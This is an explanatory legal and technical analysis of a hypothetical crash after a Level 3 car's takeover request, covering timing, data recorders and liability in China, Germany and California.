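The commuter's Level 3 car is driving at 120 km/h when it issues a takeover request. She touches the wheel after 6 seconds. At 8 seconds, the car hits a stationary lorry and injures its driver. If the car kept a constant speed, the lorry was 267 metres away when the request began.

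| Time after the request | Distance to the lorry | What was still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 267 m | The car asks her to take over |
| 4.1 s | 130 m | The lorry comes within the minimum detection range in Regulation 157 |
| 4.7 s | 111 m | Last chance to stop by braking at 5 m/s² |
| 5.8 s | 73 m | Last chance to stop by braking at 7.6 m/s² on a dry road |
| 6 s | 67 m | She touches the wheel |
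| 8 s | 0 m | The car hits the lorry |

By the time she touched the wheel, braking alone could not have prevented the crash. She might have avoided it by steering into the next lane, but only if that lane was empty. The system had a better chance, because it should have detected the lorry early enough to stop.

At 60 km/h, she would have had a better chance too. The lorry would have been 33 metres away when she touched the wheel, and the car would have needed about 23 metres to stop, including the distance travelled while braking built up. She would have had just over half a second to start braking, so a court could more reasonably ask why she didn't.

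**Who was driving at the moment of impact?**

A touch on the wheel does not complete a takeover under Regulation 157, so investigators would first have to find out whether the system switched off:

- If it stayed on, the system was still driving and should have braked for the lorry.
- If it switched off after confirming that she was attentive, she was driving for up to 2 seconds. The manufacturer would still have to explain why the system had not already braked.
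- If it switched off without checking her attention, it broke the regulation.

The manufacturer could not defend itself by pointing out that the 10-second waiting period had not ended, because the system must stop for a blocked lane even during that period.

**Which records would decide it?**

The driving data recorder should show when the request began and when the system switched off. But each recorded time can be off by up to a second, so a recorded gap of 2 seconds could actually be anything from zero to 4 seconds.

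An event data recorder typically stores speed and braking for the last 5 seconds before a crash. In this case, its recording would start 3 seconds after the request. It could show whether anyone braked, but not what the system detected or where the commuter was looking. For that, investigators would need the sensor logs and any stored images from the driver-monitoring camera.

California requires automated vehicles to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. That would cover the whole sequence, but the law refers to a collision that occurs while the vehicle is in autonomous mode. If the system switched off at 6 seconds, the manufacturer could argue that the requirement did not apply.

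**What would happen in each place?**

China's draft law would hold the manufacturer responsible for any traffic violation if the system was still on. If the system had switched off, the car would count as an ordinary one and the commuter could be responsible, even though she had almost no chance to stop. The draft does not expressly require a Level 3 user to respond to a takeover request, so it offers little guidance on whether 6 seconds was too slow. A compensation claim would depend on fault, a possible defect and the recorded data.

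In Germany, the lorry driver could claim from the car's insurer whichever version was true. The dispute would be about whether the commuter took over "without delay" and whether the insurer could recover its money from the manufacturer. She would have a good argument that 6 seconds was fast enough, since the UN rules normally allow at least 10, but a German court would not have to equate "without delay" with the UN period. The lorry's side might bear part of the loss if the lorry had stopped unlawfully or without warning lights.

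If the car went on the market after 9 December 2026, the lorry driver could also use the new product liability rules. The court would probably presume a defect if the system switched off without checking the commuter's attention.

In California, a jury could decide that the manufacturer, the commuter and the lorry's operator were each partly at fault. The records would matter as much as in Europe, and the lawyers could demand them before trial.

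| Place | Main question | Deciding records | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Was the system active, and did a defect cause the crash? | Switch-off time; sensor logs | The draft law itself; the user's duty; who pays for a system's fault |
| Germany | Did the driver take over without delay, and was the car defective? | Times of the request and takeover; driver monitoring | How many seconds "without delay" allows |
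| California | How should the jury divide fault? | Sensor data; driver monitoring; warnings shown | What to expect of a Level 3 driver; whom to cite |

China could still fix the weakness in its draft. If responsibility depends only on whether the system was on at the moment of the violation, a manufacturer benefits when its car hands over control just before a crash. NHTSA's crash-reporting order avoids this problem by covering any crash in which the system was on during the previous 30 seconds. China could presume that the manufacturer is responsible for violations within a similar period after a takeover request, unless the manufacturer shows that the driver had a fair chance to prevent them.
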